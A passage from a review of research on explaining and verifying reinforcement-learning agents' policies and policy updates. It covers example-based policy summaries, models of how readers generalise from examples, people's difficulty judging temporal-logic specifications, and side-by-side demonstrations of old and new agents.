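Many explanations don't determine a single answer. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader can't use an explanation of how a model summarises news to predict the exact words of the next summary, but can use it to narrow down the possibilities. Similarly, "Steer round people" rules out waiting but leaves open whether the robot will pass on the left or the right. A score for explanations of policies would need to give credit for narrowing down the possibilities.

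### When a model ranks explanations as people do

A stand-in may not need to match people's scores if it ranks explanations in the same order. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested this on 14 AI models, using adapted versions of five human studies with tasks such as learning to predict blood alcohol or deciding whether to watch a recommended film. The average rank correlation with people was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

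Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. A random ranking of three conditions has a one in two chance of correlating positively with the human ranking and a one in six chance of matching it exactly, so agreement in any one of these studies is weak evidence. The differences between groups of people could also be small. In the blood alcohol study, the three groups got 59.0%, 61.4% and 63.6% right.

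Kenny and colleagues derive a condition under which the order is sure to survive. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ the amounts by which the model overestimates them. The model ranks the explanations correctly if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

A language model's scores can be far from people's and still show which explanation works better, as long as they are off by similar amounts for both. That seems unlikely with complete and contrastive explanations, because a person has to remember the old policy, while a model can have it in its prompt. In the maze, people got 90% right with the large complete trees and 80% with the large contrastive ones. A model that answered perfectly with both would overestimate people by 10 points in the first case and 20 in the second, so the two explanations would appear equally good.

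### What a stand-in would have to predict

A score can replace a human test of an update explanation only if it predicts how much the explanation helps readers beyond what they already assume. Someone who assumes the update changed nothing would already predict 86% of the hospital robot's steps correctly, so the explanation might have added very little to a simulated reader's overall score of 90%.

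The prediction must also depend on how well the reader knows the old policy. Running time and size depend only on the text, so they are the same for a nurse with a year's experience and one who started on Monday. CoXAM can represent this difference because it includes how often and how recently a person has used a rule, but nobody has tested it on explanations that say "same as before".

If a score predicted how well people can simulate an agent, that wouldn't justify using it to choose explanations for verification. In the apartment experiments, choosing by such a score would have meant showing the short formula even to people whose job was to catch inflated prices, although seeing the formula made those prices harder to catch. A score meant for verification needs to predict how many bad updates people approve and how many good ones they reject.

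The check needs new people and new explanations, including some that developers chose for their high scores, because the simulator's predictions of human decisions were most optimistic for those. It also needs more comparisons than anyone has made. Guessing would pick the better explanation in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time, but the maze experiment supplies just four pairs, and in two of them people were not significantly faster with either tree. Until there are more such experiments, the most defensible use of these scores is to discard weak explanations before testing the rest on people.

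## Predicting an agent from a few examples of its behaviour

A developer can explain a policy by showing what the agent does in a few states and letting the reader infer the rest, rather than describing the policy in general terms with rules or formulas. Such a set of examples is a *policy summary*, and a budget k limits how many examples it contains. Summaries also work for agents whose policies nobody can write as a short list of rules. But the reader has to generalise, and two people can generalise differently from the same examples.

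### Moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select examples by how much is at stake. Their algorithm runs the agent many times and keeps short clips around the most important states. The importance of a state s is

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A state is important if the worst action there would cost much more than the best one.

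Forty people watched five-clip summaries of pairs of Pac-Man agents and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They picked the better agent more often from important clips than from random ones, and much more often than from the opening clips of a game. The opening clips were especially misleading when the two agents differed most, apparently because the best agent took risks early. In one comparison, people chose better with important clips than with random ones but were no more confident. In a second experiment, with 48 people, a version of the clip-selection algorithm that avoided similar clips helped with the hardest comparison.

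These results are about choosing between agents, and someone can see that one agent catches more ghosts without being able to say where it will turn next. Choosing examples by importance also ignores what the reader already believes, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) points out. This is a serious problem after an update, because the agent's behaviour may not have changed in the most important states. If the hospital robot's most consequential decision is to return to the charger, summaries of the old and new robots might both show that and leave out the chime. A developer who has both policies can choose examples where the two differ, as in *Assessing Policy Updates*.

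### Two readers of the same examples

To choose examples for prediction, a developer needs a model of how the reader will generalise. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, whose first author also led the alien experiments, look for the set T of k state-action pairs that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

Here π is the agent's policy, M is a model of the reader, and π̂(T, M) is the policy such a reader would reconstruct from the examples. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

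They compare two models. An *imitator* predicts that the agent will do what it did in the most similar examples. A *goal inferrer* works out which reward would explain the examples, then plans how an agent would pursue it. The second approach is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward.

Suppose the hospital robot sometimes finds wet floor on its route, and a nurse sees two examples of what it does:

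| | Wet squares ahead | Extra steps to go round | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 2 | Goes round |
| Second example | 1 | 8 | Drives through |
| New case | 4 | 6 | ? |

Both examples have one wet square, so an imitator can tell them apart only by the length of the detour. Six extra steps are closer to eight than to two, so the imitator predicts that the robot will drive through.

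A goal inferrer might assume that the robot loses one point for each step and c points for each wet square. The first example then shows that c is at least 2, and the second that it is at most 8. In the new case, the robot would lose 4c points, which is at least 8, by driving through, but only 6 by going round. The goal inferrer therefore predicts that the robot will go round, without needing to know c exactly.

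Either reader could be right. The goal inferrer is right if the robot loses points for each wet square. But a programmer might have written the rule "go round if it takes fewer than five extra steps", which also fits both examples and makes the robot drive through in the new case.

The two readers also need different examples. An imitator needs examples spread over the kinds of situation the robot meets. A goal inferrer learns most from close decisions, because they narrow the range for c. In general, if the agent takes action a in state s instead of another action a′, its reward weights w must satisfy

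w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the expected total of each feature, such as steps or wet squares, if the agent starts with a and then follows its policy. For the first example, this gives −2 + c ≥ 0. To build a summary for goal inferrers, Lage and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps adding short runs until every reward that fits them would lead to the agent's policy, or until the budget runs out.

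After an update, readers also remember how the old policy behaved. Suppose a nurse who has spent a year watching the old robot wait for people sees the new one steer round a visitor at the ward door. An imitator might expect the new robot to steer round people at that door and wait everywhere else, since remembered examples from those other places match them more closely than the new example does. A goal inferrer might conclude that the robot now tries harder to save time, and expect it to steer round people everywhere.

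### Nine predictions by 147 people

Lage and colleagues tested both kinds of summary on people who had no earlier policy to remember. One agent used six measurements from a simulated patient to choose between four combinations of two HIV drugs. The other moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had a fixed reward. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that medical knowledge wouldn't help.

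Each of the 147 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, saw one agent and one summary, with 12 examples for HIV or 24 for the grid. The summary stayed on the screen while they predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The researchers also gave the summaries to two algorithms, one for each model of the reader. The shares of correct predictions were:

| Reader | Summary made for | HIV | Grid |
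|---|---|---|---|
| People | Imitators | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| People | Goal inferrers | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Imitating algorithm | Imitators | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Imitating algorithm | Goal inferrers | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Goal-inferring algorithm | Imitators | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Goal-inferring algorithm | Goal inferrers | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Guessing | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

For the HIV agent, the summary made for imitators helped people get about one more answer right out of nine (p < 0.001). This fits how they said they reasoned. Of the people who saw this agent, 78% said they compared new patients with the examples, and only one person described inferring a goal.

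On the grid, the kind of summary made no significant difference. About 27% of people described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Those who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Inferring a goal may have improved people's predictions, or people who understood the agent for other reasons may have found it easier to name its goal.

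Even the people who described a goal did no better with the summary made for goal inferrers. With only 20 such people, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. But the goal-inferring algorithm improved from 0.22 to 1.00 with the same change of summary, and a benefit that large would have been hard to miss.

With enough examples, a summary for goal inferrers provably lets any reader who finds a reward that fits them and plans perfectly act as the agent does, except where two actions are equally good. The algorithm got all nine grid predictions right, but people given the same 24 examples got 37% right. The proof shows that the examples contain enough information for a reader who considers the right features, rejects every reward that doesn't fit, and plans without mistakes. Some people considered the wrong features. They thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although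 the instructions said that it went only by tile colour.

A contrastive explanation is sufficient in the same sense, as long as the reader can recall and apply the old policy. A developer cannot infer from either kind of sufficiency how many actions people will predict correctly.

The algorithms' scores overstate how much a mismatched summary usually hurts prediction, because the researchers chose summaries and test states that showed the contrast clearly. Across all the HIV states outside the summary, the imitating algorithm scored 0.89 with its own kind of summary and 0.76 with the other kind. An imitator with the wrong summary might therefore do reasonably well on ordinary cases and badly on a few.

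People seem to infer goals more readily in some tasks than in others. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots that moved around a grid, one of them a taxi that avoided mud. People watched demonstrations, predicted routes and saw corrections. Of the 25 who also had to explain their answers in writing, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and penalties, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Those 15 generally predicted routes better than the others.

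Lage and colleagues suggest that people imitate when a domain is unfamiliar. Most people are used to choosing a route, but few have ever read six disguised blood measurements. If the suggestion is right, a nurse might infer a delivery robot's goals but imitate when predicting a treatment recommender, so the two agents would need different kinds of summary.

Narayan also tested whether people learned more if they explained their predictions or corrected a wrong route. Narayan concludes that both helped people remember the policy a day later, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for points lost).

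### Familiar examples, unfamiliar rooms

A summary drawn from an agent's normal runs can't show what the agent does in situations it doesn't normally meet. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested a way to show this behaviour. Their agent had to reach a goal in a grid with four connected rooms. In the first task, it had learned to reach the goal from one room but usually failed from another.

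Participants watched ten videos of the agent. One group saw random runs from the usual starting room. A second saw runs from the same room that included *critical states*, where the agent was surest of its action. The third saw *counterfactual trajectories*, in which a separate program interrupted the agent, walked it to a random reachable place, and then handed back control.

People then predicted the agent's behaviour from new starting points. In the first task, they chose which of three videos showed what the agent would do next. In the second, they said whether it would reach the goal.

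| Videos | Chose the right continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |

Participants who saw the counterfactual videos did significantly better in the first task, but only because the other videos were so misleading. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. One of the wrong continuations showed an agent reaching the goal, and people who had only seen successful runs probably chose it. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

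People who saw the counterfactual videos didn't learn much either. Someone who had learned only that the agent fails in the new room could have ruled out the successful continuation and been right 50% of the time by guessing between the other two.

In the second task, the groups did not differ significantly. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who answered "failure" every time would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

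The samples were small, with 10 people per group in the first task and 17 to 21 in the second. The maze was also simple enough for the researchers to write a perfect program for moving the agent to new places. For a real robot, someone would have to build or train such a program.

The idea suits updates, though, because a developer could use it to put the simulated hospital robot into states missing from records of the old policy, such as halfway round a bed with a low battery. But the developer has to think of that situation first, or generate enough situations for it to turn up by chance. With a limit of ten videos, a rare situation could easily be missing.

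### Letting people choose the examples

Readers might choose better examples than an algorithm does, because they know best what confuses them. A smaller change is to test readers and adapt the examples to their mistakes. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) did this in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* and reduced *regret* by 43% relative to a baseline. Regret is the number of points that people's predicted routes lost compared with the best routes.

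Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let people choose some of the examples they saw. Each of 24 participants learned the policies of three simulated robots, with a limit of 25 examples per robot. For one robot, an algorithm chose the examples. For another, the participant set up states and saw what the robot would do in them. For the third, the participant could divide the examples between the two methods. Participants then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about each robot's next action.

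Participants got 75% right on average. They did better with the mixed method than with the algorithm alone for all three robots, most clearly for one that sorted recycling (90% against 68%). People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those who used the mixed method. However, the overall effect of the method was not significant (p = 0.17), and only eight people used each method with each robot.

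The budget of 25 examples also favoured the participants' own choices, because the algorithm's examples came in runs of five consecutive steps. They therefore covered five stretches of behaviour, whereas participants could ask about 25 unrelated states. Some of the benefit may have come from this variety, which an algorithm could also provide.

Policy size did not reliably predict how hard a policy was to understand. Many people quickly understood the recycling robot, which had about 80,000 states, but struggled with a navigation robot that had 400. Qian and Unhelkar attribute this to unexpected behaviour, such as driving backwards. A small update could be just as hard to learn if it goes against what people expect.

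Letting people choose the examples may help more with verification, where they often have a particular suspicion to check. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool that finds clips matching a description, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4", which users enter through drop-down menus. In a first study, 38 people without training in logic matched descriptions to clips or plain text, and about 90% correctly answered four of the six questions.

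In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for the trigger of a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Eight students used the query tool, and five had 40 clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS. The students watched two videos and suggested triggers, then tested their suggestions with their clips.

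The average score of the students with queries rose from 1.0 to 1.88 on a scale from 0 to 3, while that of the students without queries fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the eight students with queries had identified the exact trigger by the end, compared with one of the five without. The students with queries also watched fewer clips while testing their ideas, an average of 30 compared with 47.

Part of the drop in the second group's scores came from the scoring method. At first, a student could earn 2 points for naming the right trigger among several, but at the end students had to choose one trigger and could no longer score 2. Three of the five students with fixed clips had started with 2 points. The groups were also too small for a statistical test. Still, the students' comments suggest why queries would help. To test whether lane 2 matters, someone needs to see the car above another car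 in a different lane, and a fixed set of clips may not include that.

Answers to questions about agents' behaviour can help people predict it even when they don't choose the questions. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied teams in which each robot follows its own policy. In one experiment, 21 people used answers to questions such as when two robots do a task together. They predicted the team's behaviour significantly better with answers from the paper's new method than with answers from an earlier one. The researchers chose the questions, so the experiment did not test whether people benefit from choosing their own.

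In their other experiment, 20 people read summaries of which robots do which tasks and in what order. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a compact summary of the team's three most common plans, and 3.1 with separate diagrams for each robot. The diagrams were longer and didn't directly show how the robots worked together, so the improvement may have come from the information about teamwork rather than from brevity.

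To learn about an update through queries, people have to know what to ask. A nurse who hasn't heard about the chime has no reason to request clips of the hospital robot at doorways, and may use every request on situations involving people and low batteries. A list of changed actions could point the nurse to the doorways, and the clips could then show what happens there, but none of these studies tested that combination.

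## Checking an agent's plan against a formal specification

No number of clips can show that the hospital robot never passes within a metre of a patient, because that requires a statement about everything the robot might do. Engineers write such statements in *temporal logic*, a mathematical language for what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. A formula can be one line long and has an exact meaning, which makes it appealing as a sparse explanation. But people were often wrong when researchers asked them whether a formula ruled out every bad outcome.

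### One line, many behaviours

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a version for quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. Let d be the robot's distance in metres from the nearest person, and n the number of the square it is on. Someone might specify a delivery like this:

G[0,60](d ≥ 1) ∧ F[0,60](n = 20)

G ("globally") means that the condition after it holds throughout the time window in square brackets, which is given in seconds from now. F ("finally") means that the condition after it holds at least once in the window, and ∧ means "and". The formula means that the robot stays at least a metre from everyone for the next 60 seconds, and that at some point in that time it is on square 20, the end of its route.

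A robot would satisfy this formula even if it reached square 20 and left without delivering the parcel, or if it delivered the parcel but bumped into a nurse one second after the time window closed.

Unlike a policy, a specification usually permits many courses of action, so a reader can't use it to predict the robot's next move. The reader can use it for verification, but has to check whether everything it permits is acceptable.

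Even trained people misread the operators. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested 29 researchers and students taking a logic course on linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL that counts steps instead of seconds. Students made mistakes in about 23% of their translations from formulas into English, and researchers in 15%. The error rates for translating English into formulas were 47% and 28%. Many errors involved "until". The formula for "chime until the door opens" requires the door to open eventually, but in one survey half the students appeared to think it didn't. Other errors came from assuming an "always" that the formula didn't contain. The formula for "if the light is red, it is red three steps later" applies only to the first step unless it begins with G, the "always" operator.

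Training may help people avoid mistakes with linear temporal logic. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor built around these mistakes. However, checking a plan against a specification takes more than knowing the logic's operators.

### Does this formula guarantee a win?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. On a grid, a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. Each specification limited the plans that blue could follow. Participants chose one of three answers:

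- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that meets it loses.

Each participant practised with feedback and then judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

On average, people got 45% of answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

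The format didn't significantly affect accuracy, although people tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. Formula length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, had no significant effect either.

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (correlation 0.28). But the 13 who knew the field best were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right, so neither group's confidence was a reliable guide to which judgements to trust.

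Participants also tended to approve specifications they should have rejected. Most of their judgments were correct for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. This shortcut gives the right answer for every valid specification, but the wrong one for any specification that allows both wins and losses. Someone who reviewed policy updates this way would approve any update that could go well, even if it could also go badly.

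People do better when they only have to compare a description with one behaviour, as in the first study of *ASQ-IT*, whose queries correspond to temporal logic formulas. Most mistakes in that study came from confusing which car was behind which, or from ignoring the constraints on what happened during the clip. Judging a specification, by contrast, requires considering every possible clip.

Researchers had mostly assumed that people could check an agent's plan against a formal specification. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable or something similar, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

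### Making people show their work

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to explore a specification before judging it. The game was simpler, but the specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. The blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player, and people could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

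Four of the 55 participants thought aloud, and the researchers analysed them separately. The other 51 were split into three groups, and each participant judged whether each of ten specifications was valid. One group simply answered, while the other two had to draw routes first. They needed three routes that met the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that met the specification and lost before they could answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

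| | No routes | Routes, unchecked | Routes, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Gave up | 4 of 17 | 3 of 18 | 1 of 16 |

The first two rows leave out the people who gave up. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The groups were small, though, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of checked routes runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16, so a useful benefit remains possible.

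Overall accuracy was 65%, 15 points above the 50% expected from random guessing. In the first study it was 45%, 12 points above the 33% expected from guessing. People's confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups.

One losing route that meets the specification proves the specification invalid, but three winning routes prove only that blue can win, which is also true of many bad specifications. I suspect this is partly why the exercise failed. The routes people drew fit this explanation. In the unchecked group, 34% of routes broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that met it than people who correctly rejected it, so some of the correct rejections rested on a losing route that the specification already ruled out.

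One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught, then checking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or recruiting people who already do this for a living, such as compliance officers. They also suggest that software could find these cases. STL can measure the margin by which a behaviour meets a formula. For G[0,60](d ≥ 1), the margin is the robot's smallest distance from anyone, minus one metre. A run in which the robot passes someone at 1.02 metres has a margin of 0.02 and might be worth showing to a nurse. The researchers did not test these ideas.

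### What a machine can settle

One obvious reply is that people shouldn't do this checking by hand. A *model checker* is a program that examines every state a system can reach and determines whether the system can violate a formula. Other programs, such as the one in *STLSat* (2026), check whether any behaviour could satisfy an STL formula. Since the rules for winning both games were exact, software could in principle have answered every question that participants got wrong.

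This reply is right about the games. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for aims that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", because they needed an exact aim for each question to have a correct answer. In a hospital, though, somebody first has to turn the aim into a formula, and a model checker can't verify that the formula matches the aim.

| Question about an updated robot | Who can settle it |
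|---|---|
| Does the new policy meet the formula? | A model checker, given an accurate model of the robot and the ward |
| Can any behaviour meet the formula? | A satisfiability checker |
| Does the new formula permit anything the old one ruled out? | A satisfiability checker |
| Does the formula capture what staff and patients want? | People |

Software engineers often call the first question verification and the last one validation. Someone who wants to know whether an update is good needs an answer to both.

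The third question is the most useful one for a sparse explanation. Suppose the old formula was G[0,60](d ≥ 1) and the new one is G[0,60](d ≥ 1 ∨ v ≤ 0.3), where v is the robot's speed in metres per second and ∨ means "or". A contrastive explanation would be that the robot may now come within a metre of people if it moves at 0.3 metres per second or slower. This doesn't make it obvious that the robot could creep forward until it presses against a patient's leg. A program could find that behaviour by searching for one that meets the new formula and breaks the old one, and a nurse could reject it without reading any logic. If the program instead proved that every behaviour meeting the new formula also met the old one, anyone happy with the old limits would know that the update hadn't loosened them.

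Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and gives an example of a gap that experts missed. A program had to find the elements that two lists share. Its specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. The reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list meets it. An automated test exposed the gap by altering correct results and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. This test still needs examples of correct results, which must reflect what somebody wants.

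Favourable ratings don't rule out such gaps. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained programmers rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, but people can rate a specification highly without noticing what it fails to exclude.

### Formulas translated back into English

Several recent systems let people approve a formula without seeing it. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) uses a language model to translate a requirement into STL. The system then restates the formula in English without using the original requirement, and the user accepts the restatement or asks for a correction. In one example, a projector blind had to stay closed for five minutes, but the first formula used F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"). In the restatement, the blind would be closed "at some point" in the next 300 seconds, which made the mistake easy to see.

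Ye and Yin ran 280 sessions with real users, who accepted a formula in 202 of them. Users accepted a formula in 154 of the 160 sessions with the four strongest language models. The paper doesn't report how many of these formulas were correct. Experts confirmed 629 of 634 other accepted formulas, but a panel of language models, rather than users, had accepted those.

A careless user could undo much of the benefit. In a simulation where the user wrongly accepted 10% of bad formulas, the user accepted a weaker translator's formulas 92% of the time, but the share that were correct fell from 76% to 62.5%. The strongest translator lost only about two percentage points because it produced few bad formulas. People in the capture-the-flag study misjudged far more than 10% of the bad specifications, though checking one English sentence should be much easier than their task.

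An English restatement can also hide a mistake. One requirement was that whenever a driver pressed the hazard switch or an automatic emergency call went out, the hazard lights had to start flashing within half a second. After seven rounds, the automated judge accepted a formula that stated both rules correctly but had lost the G operator. As printed, the formula covers only a switch press or call at the first instant. The paper presents this as a successful repair. It gives the restatement as both rules must hold, which a reader would naturally take to mean at all times, much as Greenman and colleagues' participants did.

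*VeriPlan* (2025) restates each rule in English for the user to confirm, then uses a model checker to test the plan against the confirmed rules. Twelve people used it to plan schedules, recipes or hospital transfers with a language model. They rated the system as more useful and better performing with the confirmation step than without it, but the study didn't measure whether they caught wrong rules. One of the system's templates turns "after the children are picked up from school, there will be a designated playtime" into a formula that requires both events but allows them in either order. If the English version kept the word "after", a user would have no reason to object, and the model checker would enforce the wrong rule.

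### Asking about cases instead

People may find it easier to judge a single case than a general statement, whether the statement is in logic or English. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and has the user decide what the output should be. For the program that finds shared elements, the user might decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder eliminates every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

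*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. In its example, a user wants a robot to pick things up and deliver them. The current formula requires every pickup to be followed by a delivery at some later step. The program finds a run that this formula allows and a rival formula forbids, in which the robot picks up twice and delivers once. The user rejects the run, so the program drops the current formula. Examples can help experts too. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), researchers with backgrounds in logic found that a tool that generates behaviours meeting a formula helped them correct their own drafts.

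For an update, the comparison would be between the old and new formulas, and the user would see only runs that one permits and the other forbids. The choice of run would still matter, because a nurse would learn much less from seeing the robot pass someone at 99 centimetres than from seeing it pressed against a patient's leg, though both break the old one-metre rule.

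## Judging an updated agent from side-by-side demonstrations

Someone who has corrected an agent may want to watch the old and new policies side by side before deciding which to keep. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested how well people make that decision. Few experiments come closer to having people verify an actual update, although people watched a demonstration instead of reading a list of changes. Each demonstration showed both policies from a single starting situation, and people's accuracy depended heavily on which one they saw.

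### Finding disagreements

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, had already developed a way to choose demonstrations that contrast two agents. If a developer summarises the agents separately, for example with HIGHLIGHTS clips, the summaries may cover different situations, so viewers can't see how both agents would act in the same one. Amitai and Amir's program, DISAGREEMENTS, compares both agents in the same states. A state s is a *disagreement state* if the agents choose different actions in it, so π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s).

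Most games have too many states to check one by one, so the program searches during play:

1. One agent, the Leader, plays in a simulator. At every step, the program looks up what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do.
2. If the two actions differ, the Disagreer plays on alone from that state for a fixed number of steps, h.
3. The program records where the Disagreer ended up and returns it to the disagreement state, from which it follows the Leader again.
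4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the Leader's choices determine which states come up.

Each disagreement adds only one short branch, whereas the paths in Yao and colleagues' generator split repeatedly. However, the program misses any consequence that takes more than h steps to appear. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same search to work out which outcomes each of two agents prefers.

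### Ranking by where the agents end up

Ten games can contain far more disagreements than anybody would watch, so the program ranks them. Every agent in the study has its own estimates of how good each state is. Two agents' estimates may be on different scales, so the program first rescales each agent's to run from 0 to 1. It then adds the two agents' estimates for a state to get V(s), and scores each disagreement by

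importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

where s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer have reached h steps later.

Amitai and Amir compare end points because some disagreements don't affect where the agent ends up. Two drivers may overtake a car on different sides and be in the same place a few seconds later. For the hospital robot, this ranking puts the swerve above the chime. A robot that steers round a visitor is soon several squares ahead of one that waits, and both policies assign a higher value to being further along. The chime is a disagreement state too, but it doesn't change where the robot ends up, so its importance is zero. The summary would therefore omit it, as Yao and colleagues' generator would.

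The formula has a less obvious weakness when an update changes the agent's goal. Suppose the old robot prefers a long corridor and the new one prefers a short cut through a ward:

| End point | Old robot's estimate | New robot's estimate | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Ward | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Each robot strongly prefers its own route, but the sums are equal, so the formula gives their disagreement an importance of zero. The formula works best when the agents agree on which outcome is better and only one achieves it.

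In the first version of the paper, Amitai and Amir (2021) described another score, which adds the strength of each agent's preference for its own action over the other's, so that the two preferences don't cancel out. But because that score covers only the moment of the choice, it can rank disagreements highly even when they make no difference later.

The program shows the five highest-ranked disagreements as video clips, with both agents on screen. It skips clips that overlap too much or that start or end in the same state as another clip.

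### Frogs and motorists

Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The agents played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. The best agent scored 110,000 points on average. Another, trained with the same rewards but for half as long, scored 50,000. A third had the full training but was worse at detecting oncoming cars, and scored 55,000. The half-trained and fully trained agents resemble an agent before and after an update through further training.

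Participants saw videos of each pair of agents and chose the better player. One group watched DISAGREEMENTS clips and the other watched separate HIGHLIGHTS clips for each agent. The effect sizes in the first version of the paper imply that the DISAGREEMENTS group's share of correct choices was 49 percentage points higher in both comparisons involving the best agent (p < 0.0001 for each) and 24 points higher in the comparison of the two weaker agents (p = 0.018).

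People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips often thought that the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir trace this to one clip in which the frog jumps back and forth between logs. With only five clips per agent, one odd clip can make a good agent look bad. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in satisfaction with the clips.

The DISAGREEMENTS videos also differed in showing both agents at once and running more slowly, to make two frogs easier to follow. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the side-by-side display rather than the choice of situations.

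A second study gave weaker results. In it, 45 people watched clips of simulated cars on a motorway and judged which of two cars showed more of some trait, such as keeping its distance from other vehicles. The researchers had trained each car with a different reward, and these rewards determined the correct answers. Every participant saw both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS clips. The DISAGREEMENTS clips led to significantly more correct answers for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of a distance-keeping car all happened to show it in the same lane as the other car.

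For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS clips may have misled people on one question, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). One car received a reward for speed and for a clear road ahead. In several clips its lane was empty, so it drove fast and appeared to ignore distance. Clips like these can show viewers that two agents act differently but leave them with the wrong explanation.

### Correcting an agent five times

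In neither of these studies did people watch an agent that they had helped to change. Solomon and colleagues let people correct an agent and then judge the result. The agent moved around a grid containing coloured balls, tiles of lava and an exit. It could go forward, turn left, turn right or pick something up, and each run ended at the exit or after 70 steps. Participants knew how the game was scored:

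| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Collect a blue ball | 4 |
| Collect a green ball | 2 |
| Collect a red ball | −2 |
| Enter lava | −3 |
| Take a step | −0.1 |

A green ball is therefore worth a detour of up to 20 steps, but not a walk through lava.

The researchers had trained six policies beforehand, each with different weights for the balls and the lava. Some avoided lava strongly and others hardly at all. An update switched the agent from one of these policies to another. This saved time because no agent had to be retrained during the experiment, but it meant feedback could only be used to select from existing behaviours.

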